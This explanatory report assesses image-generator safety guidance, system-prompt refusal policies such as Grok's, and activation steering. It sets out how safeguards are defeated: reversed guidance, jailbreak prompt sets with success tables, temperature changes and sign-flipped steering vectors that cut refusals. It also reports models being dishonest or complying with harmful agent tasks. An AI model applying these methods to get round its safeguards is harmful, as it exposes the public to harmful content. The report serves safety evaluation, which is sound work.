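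The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual material out of its training data. Users can't undo this filtering by changing a setting, but it had little effect on these prompts. The share of flagged images fell from 35 to 29 percent in the sexual category and stayed about the same overall, at 40 percent. The maximum preset, which users could change, lowered the overall share to 10 percent and so provided most of the protection in this test.

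Safety guidance modestly reduced image quality. A standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better, rose from 14.43 without guidance to 16.90 at the medium preset and 18.76 at the maximum. In a survey using other prompts, people judged the guided image to be at least as good in 62 to 64 percent of comparisons. They preferred the original in the rest, so some users would have a reason to turn the guidance down.

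### Who controls the safety guidance?

The researchers designed the method to be adjustable, noting that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different protection. The weak preset usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium preset may put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger ones add more clothing. For sensitive uses, such as products for children, the researchers recommend adding a filter that checks the finished image.

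According to ml-research's *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the project page for the researchers' code, safety guidance is on by default, but whoever runs the software can rewrite the safety concept or switch the guidance off. The worst setting available to that user is at least as bad as the unprotected model, which produced flagged images 39 percent of the time.

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could reverse the direction of the guidance to build a model that generates mainly inappropriate content. If users can do that, the safeguard could make the model less safe than it would be with no safeguard. The extra harm may be small if the model already produces whatever people ask for, but it would be larger if the model tends to avoid such content, because the reversed guidance could help overcome that tendency.

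They also admit that an operator who reserves the negative prompt for safety takes a vital creative tool away from users, who need it for things like removing a mustache. This is a good argument for a separate safety concept, which an operator can lock without locking the negative prompt.

The separation isn't complete, however. In MindSpore Lab's code, the user's negative prompt still replaces the unconditional prediction. The safety correction is the difference between the concept prediction and this replacement, so a negative prompt changes the safety correction too. If guidance strength is 1 or below, the software turns off safety guidance. It then displays the warning "Safety checker disabled!", which is misleading because the separate filter for finished images may still be running.

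Old safety software also needs someone to maintain it. Hugging Face now lists its version as deprecated, so people can still use it, but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes. A safety case written when the company maintained it would need an update.

### Safety guidance since 2025

More recent methods mostly try to make guidance more precise. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) argues that existing methods disturb the whole generation process when they remove one harmful element from a complicated scene. Its method uses the model's internal knowledge to detect harmful content before guiding the image away from it. *When Safety Collides* (2026) found that the directions leading away from different kinds of harm, such as sexual and violent content, diverged at every stage of generation it examined. Guidance that combines a list of 20 harms into one safety concept is therefore a compromise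 between different directions.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026) adds a decision to each image-generation step. The software estimates how strongly the emerging picture points to unsafe content and how much harmless content a correction would damage, then chooses a direct correction, a milder one or no additional correction. The paper adds this decision to Safe Latent Diffusion and to SAFREE, a method that removes unsafe meaning from the model's representation of the prompt.

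Tan and colleagues instead use a second AI model, which compares an estimate of the finished picture with a list of forbidden concepts at each step. If the model rates a concept as more likely than not to be present, the software nudges the picture away from it. The researchers tried this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and with a larger model that answers questions about images.

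Both teams tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with collections of prompts that elicit nude images, many of which earlier researchers had optimised to defeat safeguards. The attack success rates were:

| Test and protection | Ring-A-Bell prompts | UnlearnDiff prompts | MMA-Diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026: none | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| October 2026: Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
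| October 2026: Safe Latent Diffusion with the new control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| October 2026: SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| October 2026: SAFREE with the new control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |
| April 2026: none | 74.7% | 67.6% | 95.2% |
| April 2026: SAFREE | 8.8% | 25.4% | 59.0% |
| April 2026: guidance from CLIP | 10.1% | 21.8% | 15.5% |
| April 2026: guidance from the larger model | 1.3% | 7.8% | 11.5% |

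Safe Latent Diffusion barely helped against the MMA-Diffusion prompts, although its default preset had halved the share of flagged images on ordinary users' prompts. The two tests used different detectors and covered different harms, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the contrast is large enough that a result on ordinary prompts shouldn't count as evidence of protection against determined attackers. The newer methods work much better against the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

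Results from different papers are also hard to combine. SAFREE let through 27.8 percent of the Ring-A-Bell attacks in one test and 8.8 percent in the other, although both tests used the same generator, nudity detector and cut-off. Different prompts or software may explain the gap. A developer who quoted only the lower figure could claim about a third of the risk, so a safety case needs a test of the exact system that people will use.

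Even the lowest rate for the MMA-Diffusion prompts, 11.5 percent, would be poor protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 91 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some prompts work repeatedly and others never do. This helps an attacker who has found one that works.

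The gains are smaller on less hostile prompts. *Decoupled Safety Control* also used CoPro, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of unsafe content. The unprotected model produced inappropriate images 22.3 percent of the time. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this to 17.0 percent, and the new control reduced it further to 13.1 percent. With SAFREE, the new control reduced the rate from 15.3 to 8.8 percent.

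Some of the new methods reduce image quality or slow generation enough for users to notice. On a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, guidance from CLIP cut the success rate for MMA-Diffusion prompts from 63.9 to 13.7 percent. But the measure of difference from real images almost doubled, from 29.04 to 56.26, which Tan and colleagues describe as slight degradation. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method left image quality nearly unchanged but raised the time per image from about 4 seconds to 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with the larger model. Turning off the protection from the larger model would cut a user's wait by more than half, which gives the user much the same motive as programmers who bypass Claude Code's approval requests. The control in *Decoupled Safety Control* added only about 0.16 seconds to SAFREE.

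### What the attackers in these tests could change

*Decoupled Safety Control* and Tan and colleagues report attacks in which the attacker supplies a prompt and the researchers control the sampler, the software that carries out the denoising steps. *Decoupled Safety Control*, for example, fixed the type of sampler and used 50 steps throughout. Neither tested a user who changes the guidance strength or turns off the protection. Schramowski and colleagues came closer by comparing no protection with four presets, but they used the same ordinary prompts each time and no attacker chose the setting.

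These tests are therefore most relevant to a hosted service where the operator runs the sampler and the user can only type prompts. They are much less relevant to someone who runs an open-weight model at home and also controls the sampler. For that user, the results without protection are a better guide, with success rates of 68 to 96 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Tan and colleagues' method also depends on who writes the list of forbidden concepts, and they describe that list as "user-provided".

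A service that locks its safety guidance but lets customers adjust the guidance strength falls between these cases, and its operator can't rely on either set of figures. The operator could exclude strengths low enough to turn the safety guidance off, but would still need to test the protection across the remaining range. Changes made to improve image quality can also affect the protection. Gao and colleagues propose leaving classifier-free guidance off until a critical point in the denoising process. If the generator uses the plain prompted prediction until then, a negative prompt has no effect during those steps, even if the customer hasn't changed any settings.

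## Can a system prompt carry a language model's safety?

A developer or operator who wants a language model to avoid a subject usually writes an instruction in the system prompt, such as "do not help anyone make a weapon". The instruction's value depends on how reliably the model follows it when the user asks for the opposite, and on who can rewrite the prompt.

### How a system prompt acts

Before each answer, the software joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the user's new message into one sequence, with special markers to show where each part starts. It splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model uses all of them to predict its answer one token at a time. The model processes the operator's words and the user's in the same way. The markers indicate who wrote what, but the model gives the operator's words priority only to the extent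 that its developer has trained it to.

A hosted service can stop customers from deleting the developer's system prompt, because the service's computers assemble the text the model receives. But it can't stop customers from writing a message that contradicts the prompt, so it can't guarantee that the model will follow the prompt. A password check, by contrast, keeps out anyone with the wrong password, however well they argue.

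Some researchers have tried to make the system prompt easier for a model to distinguish from other text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a design called Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds a learned signal to the tokens to mark them as part of the system prompt, the user's message or other data. The model still has to learn what to do with this signal, so the system prompt's priority still comes from training.

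### Training a model to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the operator's, then the user's, and finally any text the model reads while using tools, such as a web page. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), Wallace and colleagues formalised the idea. The hierarchy covers both jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its safety rules, and prompt injection. In both, lower-priority text overrides higher-priority text.

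Developers teach models the hierarchy with examples of conflicting instructions. For *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a Claude model rewrote half of the users' requests so that they conflicted with the system prompt. The model in training was supposed to follow the system prompt and still help with the rest of the request. For example, if the system prompt required English and the user asked for a summary in French, the model was supposed to write the summary in English.

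This training is harder than it looks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, point out that it can be hard to tell whether a model failed to follow the hierarchy or simply failed to follow instructions. A model told to write exactly 50 words may write 60 because it counts badly, even if the user never asked for more. A model can also learn the shortcut of refusing too much, which makes it look obedient but reduces its usefulness.

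The OpenAI researchers built a set of training tasks to avoid these problems. They used the tasks to train GPT-5-Mini, one of the company's small models, and generated new attacks as training went on. The model's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. The improvement is large, but the remaining failures matter if the system prompt is the main protection. The average may also overstate the model's performance against new attacks, because it includes tests that resemble the training tasks.

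Other models do much worse. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions about formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the placement of the instructions made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, complied with the system prompt in only 13.2 percent of conflicts. The researchers could predict from its internal activations which side would win, so the model represented the conflict internally even though it usually followed the user. They chose formatting rules because a program can check them exactly, and they leave open whether safety conflicts work the same way.

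An operator can't simply fix this by writing "these instructions take priority over anything the user says". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* cites an earlier test, IHEval, in which performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little. A safety case that relies on a system prompt therefore needs tests of the specific model it will be used with, and an operator who switches models must test again even if the prompt stays the same.

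Researchers are still looking for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two instructions for processing a text and runs a small program for each, which produces an exact example of obeying either one, so no person or model has to judge the answers. But a program can rarely compute the right answer to a safety conflict, so a model may learn to rank formatting instructions more reliably than requests for dangerous help.

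### Mistral's safety prompt

*Safe Prompt*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes an optional flag that programmers could include in a request to the company's models. Turning it on placed a safety prompt of a few sentences before the conversation. The prompt began with "Always assist with care, respect, and truth," then told the model to be useful but secure, to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content, and to promote fairness and positivity.

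Mistral tested the prompt with a set of adversarial questions from the community that asked for forbidden content. It reported that with the prompt in place, its models declined to answer any of them. It also showed that two models still answered a harmless question about how to "kill" a Linux process, despite the violent-sounding word.

The perfect score doesn't show how much the prompt contributed, because Mistral gave no results for the same questions without it. If the models would have declined 95 percent of them anyway, the prompt accounted for only the other 5 percent. Mistral also didn't say how many questions it used. If it chose 20 at random, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and if it chose 100, as high as about 3 percent.

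The test also didn't measure how many programmers turned the flag on, or whether attackers who knew about the prompt could write messages to defeat it. One question about Linux isn't enough to show how often the prompt made the models refuse harmless requests. Such refusals are the most likely reason for a programmer to turn the flag off.

Mistral has since deprecated the flag and recommends its Custom Guardrails, which let programmers choose the categories of content to moderate and the threshold for each. This replaces a vague instruction with settings that programmers can adjust and test. Programmers still control them, so the least safe setting they can choose matters as much as before.

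### The refusal policy in Grok 4

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has relied on system prompts more openly than most. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company describes a basic refusal policy, which tells the model to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe and imminent harm through violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud, hacking and similar acts. xAI put this policy in the system prompt. It reports that the model then reasoned explicitly about the policy, refused "far more harmful requests" and became more precise about which requests to refuse. Warning the model about jailbreaks also greatly reduced their success.

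The Grok 4 model card gives results only with the safeguards in place. xAI tested the model on thousands of harmful requests, and it answered almost none of them. When xAI added a jailbreak to the user's message, the model answered 0 percent of requests, after rounding, through the API (the interface for programmers) and 1 percent on the consumer website. A jailbreak in the system prompt succeeded 1 percent of the time through the API. xAI didn't run that test on the website, where users can't write their own system prompts. Because the card has no results for the model without the policy, nobody outside the company can calculate how much the policy reduced these rates.

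The card also doesn't explain whether API customers could remove the policy. They could clearly write their own system messages, since xAI would otherwise have had no reason to test jailbreaks in them. But a customer's message might have either replaced the policy or been added to it, and the worst permitted setting would be very different in each case.

*Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), by the security company SplxAI, gives the best public estimate of the missing baseline. SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4 within days of its release. With no system prompt, the model scored 0.42 out of 100 for safety. It scored 98.81 with a basic prompt for a financial chatbot, and 100 after SplxAI's own software strengthened that prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 18.04 without a system prompt.

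SplxAI sells the software that produced the best prompt. The software rewrites a prompt after failed tests until the model resists the original attacks, so the score of 100 may reflect preparation for those particular attacks. The basic prompt also gave the chatbot a narrow job in finance, so it may have declined harmful requests simply because they were off topic. But neither problem explains why Grok 4 did so badly without a prompt.

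SplxAI tested the model in July, a month before the August version of xAI's card. If xAI hadn't yet added its policy to the API, SplxAI's result is a rough baseline for the model without it. If xAI had already added it, the policy failed almost completely against these attacks. The first explanation seems more likely, given xAI's own results in August. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* reports that SplxAI published its findings on the day xAI announced that the US federal government could use Grok 4. An agency that bought access would have needed to know whether xAI supplied the safety prompt or expected the agency to write one.

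### What changed in later Grok models

xAI answered the question about removal for its next models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the August version of the Grok 4 card, describes a fixed safety prompt that xAI inserts before every conversation. Customers can write their own system message, but xAI appends it to the fixed text. The company trained the model to put the safety policy first, the rest of the system prompt second and the user last. Customers can add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, but can't delete the policy through the normal interface. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the same arrangement.

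The fixed text and the training depend on each other. xAI says the text reduced the amount of safety training the model needed and made the model less likely to invent policies. Because xAI included the text in every evaluation of Grok Code Fast 1, readers of the card again can't separate the text's effect from that of training. A safety case could credit the two together but shouldn't count them as independent layers.

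By November 2025, xAI was putting more emphasis on training. It trained Grok 4.1 on examples of good responses to harmless and harmful requests, then tested it with the system prompt used in the product. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also disclosed that, because of an error in the settings, the results in earlier cards covered only English requests, although those cards described tests in six languages. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) described training in which the model practised reasoning about the refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests.

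The next table shows how often harmful requests or attacks succeeded in xAI's tests of these models. The agent tasks involved taking actions with tools, and in the hijacking tests an attacker tried to divert the model from its assigned job.

| Model | Harmful request, no jailbreak | Jailbreak in user message | Jailbreak in system message | Harmful agent task | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
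| Grok 4 (API) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 27% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 7% | 2% | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% | 33% |

The rise to 7 percent for Grok 4.1 may come from testing the other languages properly, from changes to the model, or both. Its lower figures under attack don't mean jailbreaks made it safer, because xAI designed that test to find requests the model would otherwise have refused. The agent columns are more worrying. Grok Code Fast 1 had the fixed safety text and refused practically all harmful requests in conversation, yet it complied with about one in six harmful agent tasks, so conversation results are weak evidence of how a model will behave when it can act.

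xAI also ran an automated audit, not reflected in the jailbreak columns, in which another AI system built detailed scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. When the scenarios included system prompts that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for Grok 4.1 and 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI describes this as a side effect of better system prompt following. The same improvement makes a model more likely to obey both a careful operator's safety prompt and a malicious customer's harmful one.

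The jailbreak test in the same card recorded a 0 percent success rate for attacks in the system message. Its attacks were single messages built from templates, which probably made them easier to recognise than the audit's longer scenarios. A safety case for API access that relied only on the jailbreak result would miss a serious weakness.

### How xAI counts the system prompt as a safeguard

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company's December 2025 plan for managing severe risks, lists system prompts as a safeguard alongside safety training and filters. Their purpose is to give the models "high-priority instructions" that enforce the basic refusal policy. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI also uses filters that watch for specific topics. For cyberattacks, it relied at the time on the refusal policy, because outside assessments had found its models less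 capable than professional hackers. Training and the system prompt therefore carried most of the protection against that kind of misuse.

The framework also states that xAI's models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety training. SplxAI's result suggests that this tendency was weak when someone attacked Grok 4.

The documents are less consistent about honesty. According to the framework, xAI uses a system prompt to instruct its models not to deceive the user. But the system prompt for Grok 4 Fast had no such instruction, and xAI advised programmers to add one if their application needed it. This produced a rare comparison with and without a safety instruction, on a test that pressures models to lie:

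| Grok 4 Fast | Dishonest answers without the instruction | Dishonest answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% |

The instruction removed more than half of the dishonest answers when the model reasoned before responding, but only about a seventh when it didn't. Customers can turn reasoning off to save time and money, which would also remove most of the instruction's effect. Image generators have a similar problem, since lowering the guidance strength weakens the negative prompt. The framework requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on this test before xAI releases a model. Without reasoning, Grok 4 Fast would have failed that requirement even with the extra instruction, though xAI released it three months before publishing this version of the framework.

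xAI then trained Grok 4.1 to be honest. The model gave dishonest answers 49 percent of the time with reasoning and 46 percent without, compared with 43 percent for Grok 4, whose system prompt included an honesty instruction. Grok 4.20 later reached 27 percent on a modified version of the test. Training protection into a model makes it harder for a customer to remove, but it isn't automatically more effective than an instruction.

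The latest cards give system prompts a smaller role. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes several layers behind refusals. Training teaches the model to refuse, while system prompts mainly encourage honesty and discourage needless refusals, with special attention to weapons of mass destruction. Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73 percent of harmful requests under attack, including attacks in the system message. In the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the rate for xAI's standard jailbreaks fell to 0.04 percent, but the rate on StrongREJECT, a public set of tests, rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. xAI adds filters only on "some deployment surfaces", so a safety case would have to specify which product it covers. Neither card repeats the audit with system prompts that encourage misuse, so it is unclear whether the weakness found in Grok 4.20 remains.

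### When another company hosts the model

Microsoft sells access to Grok through Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. Moneypenny (2026) explains in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* that Microsoft adds a safety prompt to Grok 4.1 that customers can't disable. Microsoft also tells customers not to bypass the prompt, and recommends that they write their own safety instructions and use a separate content filter. It evidently didn't expect the prompt alone to be enough, since its tests had indicated that the model might be more likely than others on the service to produce explicit or harmful content.

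For a later model, Microsoft's *grok-4.3* requires both safety messages and the content filter, but warns that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks". A contract can oblige an operator to include a safety message, but the message stays in place only if the operator complies. It could still protect against the end user of a product built on Grok, who may have no access to it, but not against an operator who ignores the contract.

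Microsoft's *grok-code-fast-1* reports that Grok Code Fast 1 was less safe than other models the company evaluated and that jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often. xAI's tests of the same model had found a jailbreak success rate of zero. Both may be right, because Microsoft tested for hateful, sexual and violent content and the glorification of self-harm, whereas xAI concentrated on serious crimes. An operator who wants to prevent hateful content can't rely on a low jailbreak rate from a test about weapons and hacking.

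Customers may not see that a host has added text. In an example from Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, a programmer sends the question "Who are you?" to a Grok 4.1 model, and the response lists 663 input tokens, though the question needs only a handful. The host or xAI has probably inserted several hundred tokens of instructions, but a customer can't tell from the count what they are. A customer who tests the model this way is testing it with those instructions, even if the request has no system prompt.

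### One prompt and one sampling setting

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, and higher temperatures make the other tokens more likely to be picked.

Temperature, a setting meant to make a model's writing more varied, can also change its safety. Real answers depend on many tokens, but suppose that a model's answer to a harmful request depends on two possible opening tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a helpful reply, and that the refusal's score is higher by 4. The probability of the helpful reply is then 1 / (1 + e^(4/T)), where T is the temperature. This is 0.03 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 1.8 percent at 1, and 12 percent at 2.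 The model would always refuse when tested at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1, someone who asked 100 times would have an 84 percent chance of getting at least one helpful reply.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2023 that this problem was common. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, they tested open-weight models that appeared safe with a default system prompt and sampling setting. Many of these models gave harmful answers when the researchers varied the settings without changing the request. Earlier safety tests had used a single configuration, although users could freely choose others.

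Models have changed a lot since then, so the old failure rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Newer results still show large differences between settings. SplxAI found a gap of 98 points between no system prompt and a basic one, and Grok 4 Fast was much less honest without reasoning. xAI's recent model cards don't compare refusal rates across temperatures. They also give coding results for Grok 4.6 at two levels of reasoning effort, but refusal results at only one. If customers can choose the other level, its safety hasn't been publicly tested.

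An operator can avoid part of this problem by fixing the temperature and reasoning effort for end users. The safety tests then need to cover only the fixed values. A developer that lets API customers choose these settings has to test the whole range or limit its safety claim to the values it tested.

### Is a system prompt a security control?

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt should not be treated as a secret or a security control. Attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by watching how the model responds, and prompt injection may override them. OWASP wants important controls to operate outside the model, in a way that people can predict and audit.

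One of OWASP's examples is a bank whose chatbot has a daily transfer limit of $5,000 written in the system prompt. If the model enforced the limit 99.9 percent of the time and customers asked for 100,000 transfers above it each month, the bank would let through about 100 forbidden transfers, and attackers would look for ways to get more through. Ordinary banking software can compare each amount with the limit and block every transfer that exceeds it. OWASP's advice is hard to fault for permissions, spending limits and access to private data.

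Harmful content is harder to check, because no simple comparison can establish whether a paragraph would help someone build a weapon. OWASP recommends having an independent system inspect the output, but that system will usually be another AI model that makes its own errors. xAI's input filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3 percent of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20 percent when the request included a prompt injection. A filter can still help a lot. If 2 percent of attacks got past a model, 20 percent got past its filter, and the failures were unrelated, only 0.4 percent would get past both. If the same wording worked against both, the figure could be as high as 2 percent.

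The main reply to OWASP is that most users aren't attacking the system prompt. For example, Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* gives operators text that instructs a model to state when its sources don't contain an answer and not to change dates, numbers or names in a summary. Someone who wants an accurate summary has no reason to get around these instructions. If they prevent 90 percent of such errors, users get almost all of that benefit even though a determined person could get the model to ignore them. An operator's system prompt also protects end users without their having to do anything, unlike Mistral's optional flag or an empty negative prompt box.

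OWASP's advice and this reply are compatible, since a system prompt can help prevent mistakes even if it doesn't stop attackers. How much a safety case can count on the prompt depends on who can change it. If an operator writes the prompt and the end user can only send messages, the safety case can count whatever protection the prompt still provides under realistic attacks in those messages. If API customers write their own system messages, a harder test is needed, using prompts that actively encourage misuse, as in xAI's audit of Grok 4.20. If a customer can remove the safety text altogether, the text provides no protection against a malicious customer, and the safety case can count only the model's training and any separate filters.

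The most useful evidence for ordinary users would compare responses to the same everyday requests with and without the system prompt, including how often the prompt causes needless refusals. An operator could run this test cheaply on a sample of its own traffic. Mistral and xAI published refusal results mainly for hostile or harmful requests and left out the comparison without the prompt, so their results give little evidence about the benefit a system prompt is best suited to provide.

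## What do steering coefficients do to a model's refusals?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Unlike a system prompt, it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Whoever runs the model can steer it without retraining. A single number, the steering coefficient, sets the strength, so they can easily offer users a slider. Researchers have built steering vectors for flattery, honesty, conscientiousness and many other traits. In 2026 several teams found that such vectors can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests, even when the trait has no obvious connection with safety.

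### How steering works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. To build a steering vector for flattery, a researcher gives the model pairs of texts that are identical except that one ends with a flattering answer and the other doesn't. The vector is the average difference between the activations at one layer:

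v = average of (activations with the trait − activations without it)

When the model is in use, the software adds the vector to the activations at that layer:

h′ = h + m × v

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the altered list and m is the steering coefficient. At m = 0 the activations don't change. A positive coefficient strengthens the trait, and a negative one pushes the model towards the opposite trait. If the coefficient is too large in either direction, the model's text becomes incoherent.

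A steering vector that makes a model refuse more can make it refuse less if someone flips the sign of its coefficient. Reversing safety guidance could similarly make an image generator less safe. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses steering to make a model more resistant to a jailbreak, but warns that the opposite sign may increase unsafe behaviour. It recommends adding safeguards that check the model's output.

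### Why a vector for another trait can affect refusals

Researchers can find a refusal direction in much the same way, by subtracting a model's average activations for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used 128 requests of each kind to compute candidate directions and 32 more of each to choose among them. They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

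Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model had only two activations and its refusal direction was (1, 0). A vector for a friendlier tone might be (−3, 4), which has a length of 5. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is (−3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 1) = −0.6. The larger part of the vector, the 4, is unrelated to refusal, but each unit of the coefficient also moves the model 3 units away from refusing.

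Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the first activation is above zero, and that it starts at 2 for a harmful request and at −2 for a harmless one:

| Coefficient | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5: refuses | 1: refuses |
| 0 | 2: refuses | −2: answers |
| 0.5 | 0.5: refuses | −3.5: answers |
| 1 | −1: answers | −5: answers |

At 0.5 the model still refuses the harmful request, but so narrowly that a weak jailbreak might succeed. At −1 the less friendly model refuses harmless requests too. Real models don't have such a simple threshold, but the example suggests that the more a vector points against refusal, the more it should raise the attack success rate. Researchers can test this prediction.

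### The March 2026 audit

Li and colleagues tested how steering coefficients affect refusals in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and the others were Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. They built vectors for nine traits, including flattery, openness, a survival instinct and "self-awareness", and tried seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. At each setting, they gave the model harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates. Another AI model judged the answers.

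Steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards self-awareness raised attack success from 4 to 42 percent, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80 percent.

The rise to 42 percent without an attack is an extreme case. On requests without a template, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 points. For this model, the average change across all traits and coefficients was 3.3 points, compared with 20.6 and 15.6 points under the two templates. Steering thus mostly weakened the models' resistance to attacks, and a test without templates would have missed most of the damage.

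A trait's name was a poor predictor of its effect. Steering towards flattery and openness generally raised attack success, as one might expect of a more compliant model. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. Judged only by attack success, the anti-LGBTQ vector would count as a safety improvement, but it is meant to make the model more hostile to a minority, and it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

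A vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. The researchers measured the effect as the rise in attack success per unit of the coefficient. Under one template, similarity explained 85 to 91 percent of the variance in this effect for five of the six models, but only 2 percent for the smallest. The smallest model may not be a true exception, because similarity explained 66 percent of its variance on plain requests and 88 percent under the other template. Each calculation used only nine vectors, so one or two unusual vectors could change the result a lot.

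The audit concludes that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap, which is true of the Qwen models under attack. With the first template, lowering a vector's cosine similarity by 0.1 added about 13 points of attack success per unit of the coefficient in the 7B model and 19 points in the 32B model. On plain requests, the same change added only 2 to 3 points at every size.

The researchers then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, which in the example above would turn (−3, 4) into (0, 4). This reduced steering's average effect on attack success by only 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models and 11 percent in the smallest. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may recreate the part they removed. Overlap with this one direction is a useful warning sign, but removing it doesn't make a vector safe.

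Ordinary capability tests wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, changed by less than 5 points for four of the models. Li and colleagues conclude that steering largely preserved general ability.

### Useful steering with harmful side effects

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds of steering that a developer might want. One made a model more willing to answer harmless requests, and the other made it write in JSON, a format that other programs can read. The researchers built both steering vectors from harmless examples. Their tests used the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another public test set, and the attacker could neither see nor change the steering.

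Steering Llama 3 8B towards compliance cut its refusals of harmless requests from 2 percent to none. But this small gain came with a large increase in harm, as the rate at which it gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests rose from 2 to 38.5 percent. The steering vector was an obvious risk because the researchers had made it by reversing the difference between refusing and complying.

More surprisingly, steering Llama 2 7B towards JSON raised its share of valid JSON from 61 to 74 percent but also raised attack success on plain requests from 0 to 11.5 percent. One automated attack succeeded against the same model 77 percent of the time without steering, 89 percent with steering towards JSON and 95 percent with steering towards compliance.

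This is probably because a refusal usually begins in the first few words of an answer, such as "I'm sorry". Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most at the start of an answer. If the answer opens with a JSON bracket instead of an apology, the model tends to continue in that format and may never refuse.

A steering coefficient can weaken safety even when end users can't change it. Everyone who uses the product, including attackers, then gets a model with weaker refusals. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to test the steered model before release, and again whenever they change the vector, the layer or the strength.

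### When a pleasant personality is the dangerous one

Personality is an obvious candidate for a slider, and developers can set it through either a system prompt or steering. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, compared the two methods using 25 personalities and about 380 harmful prompts. Average attack success was:

| Model | Personality set by system prompt | Personality set by steering |
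|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

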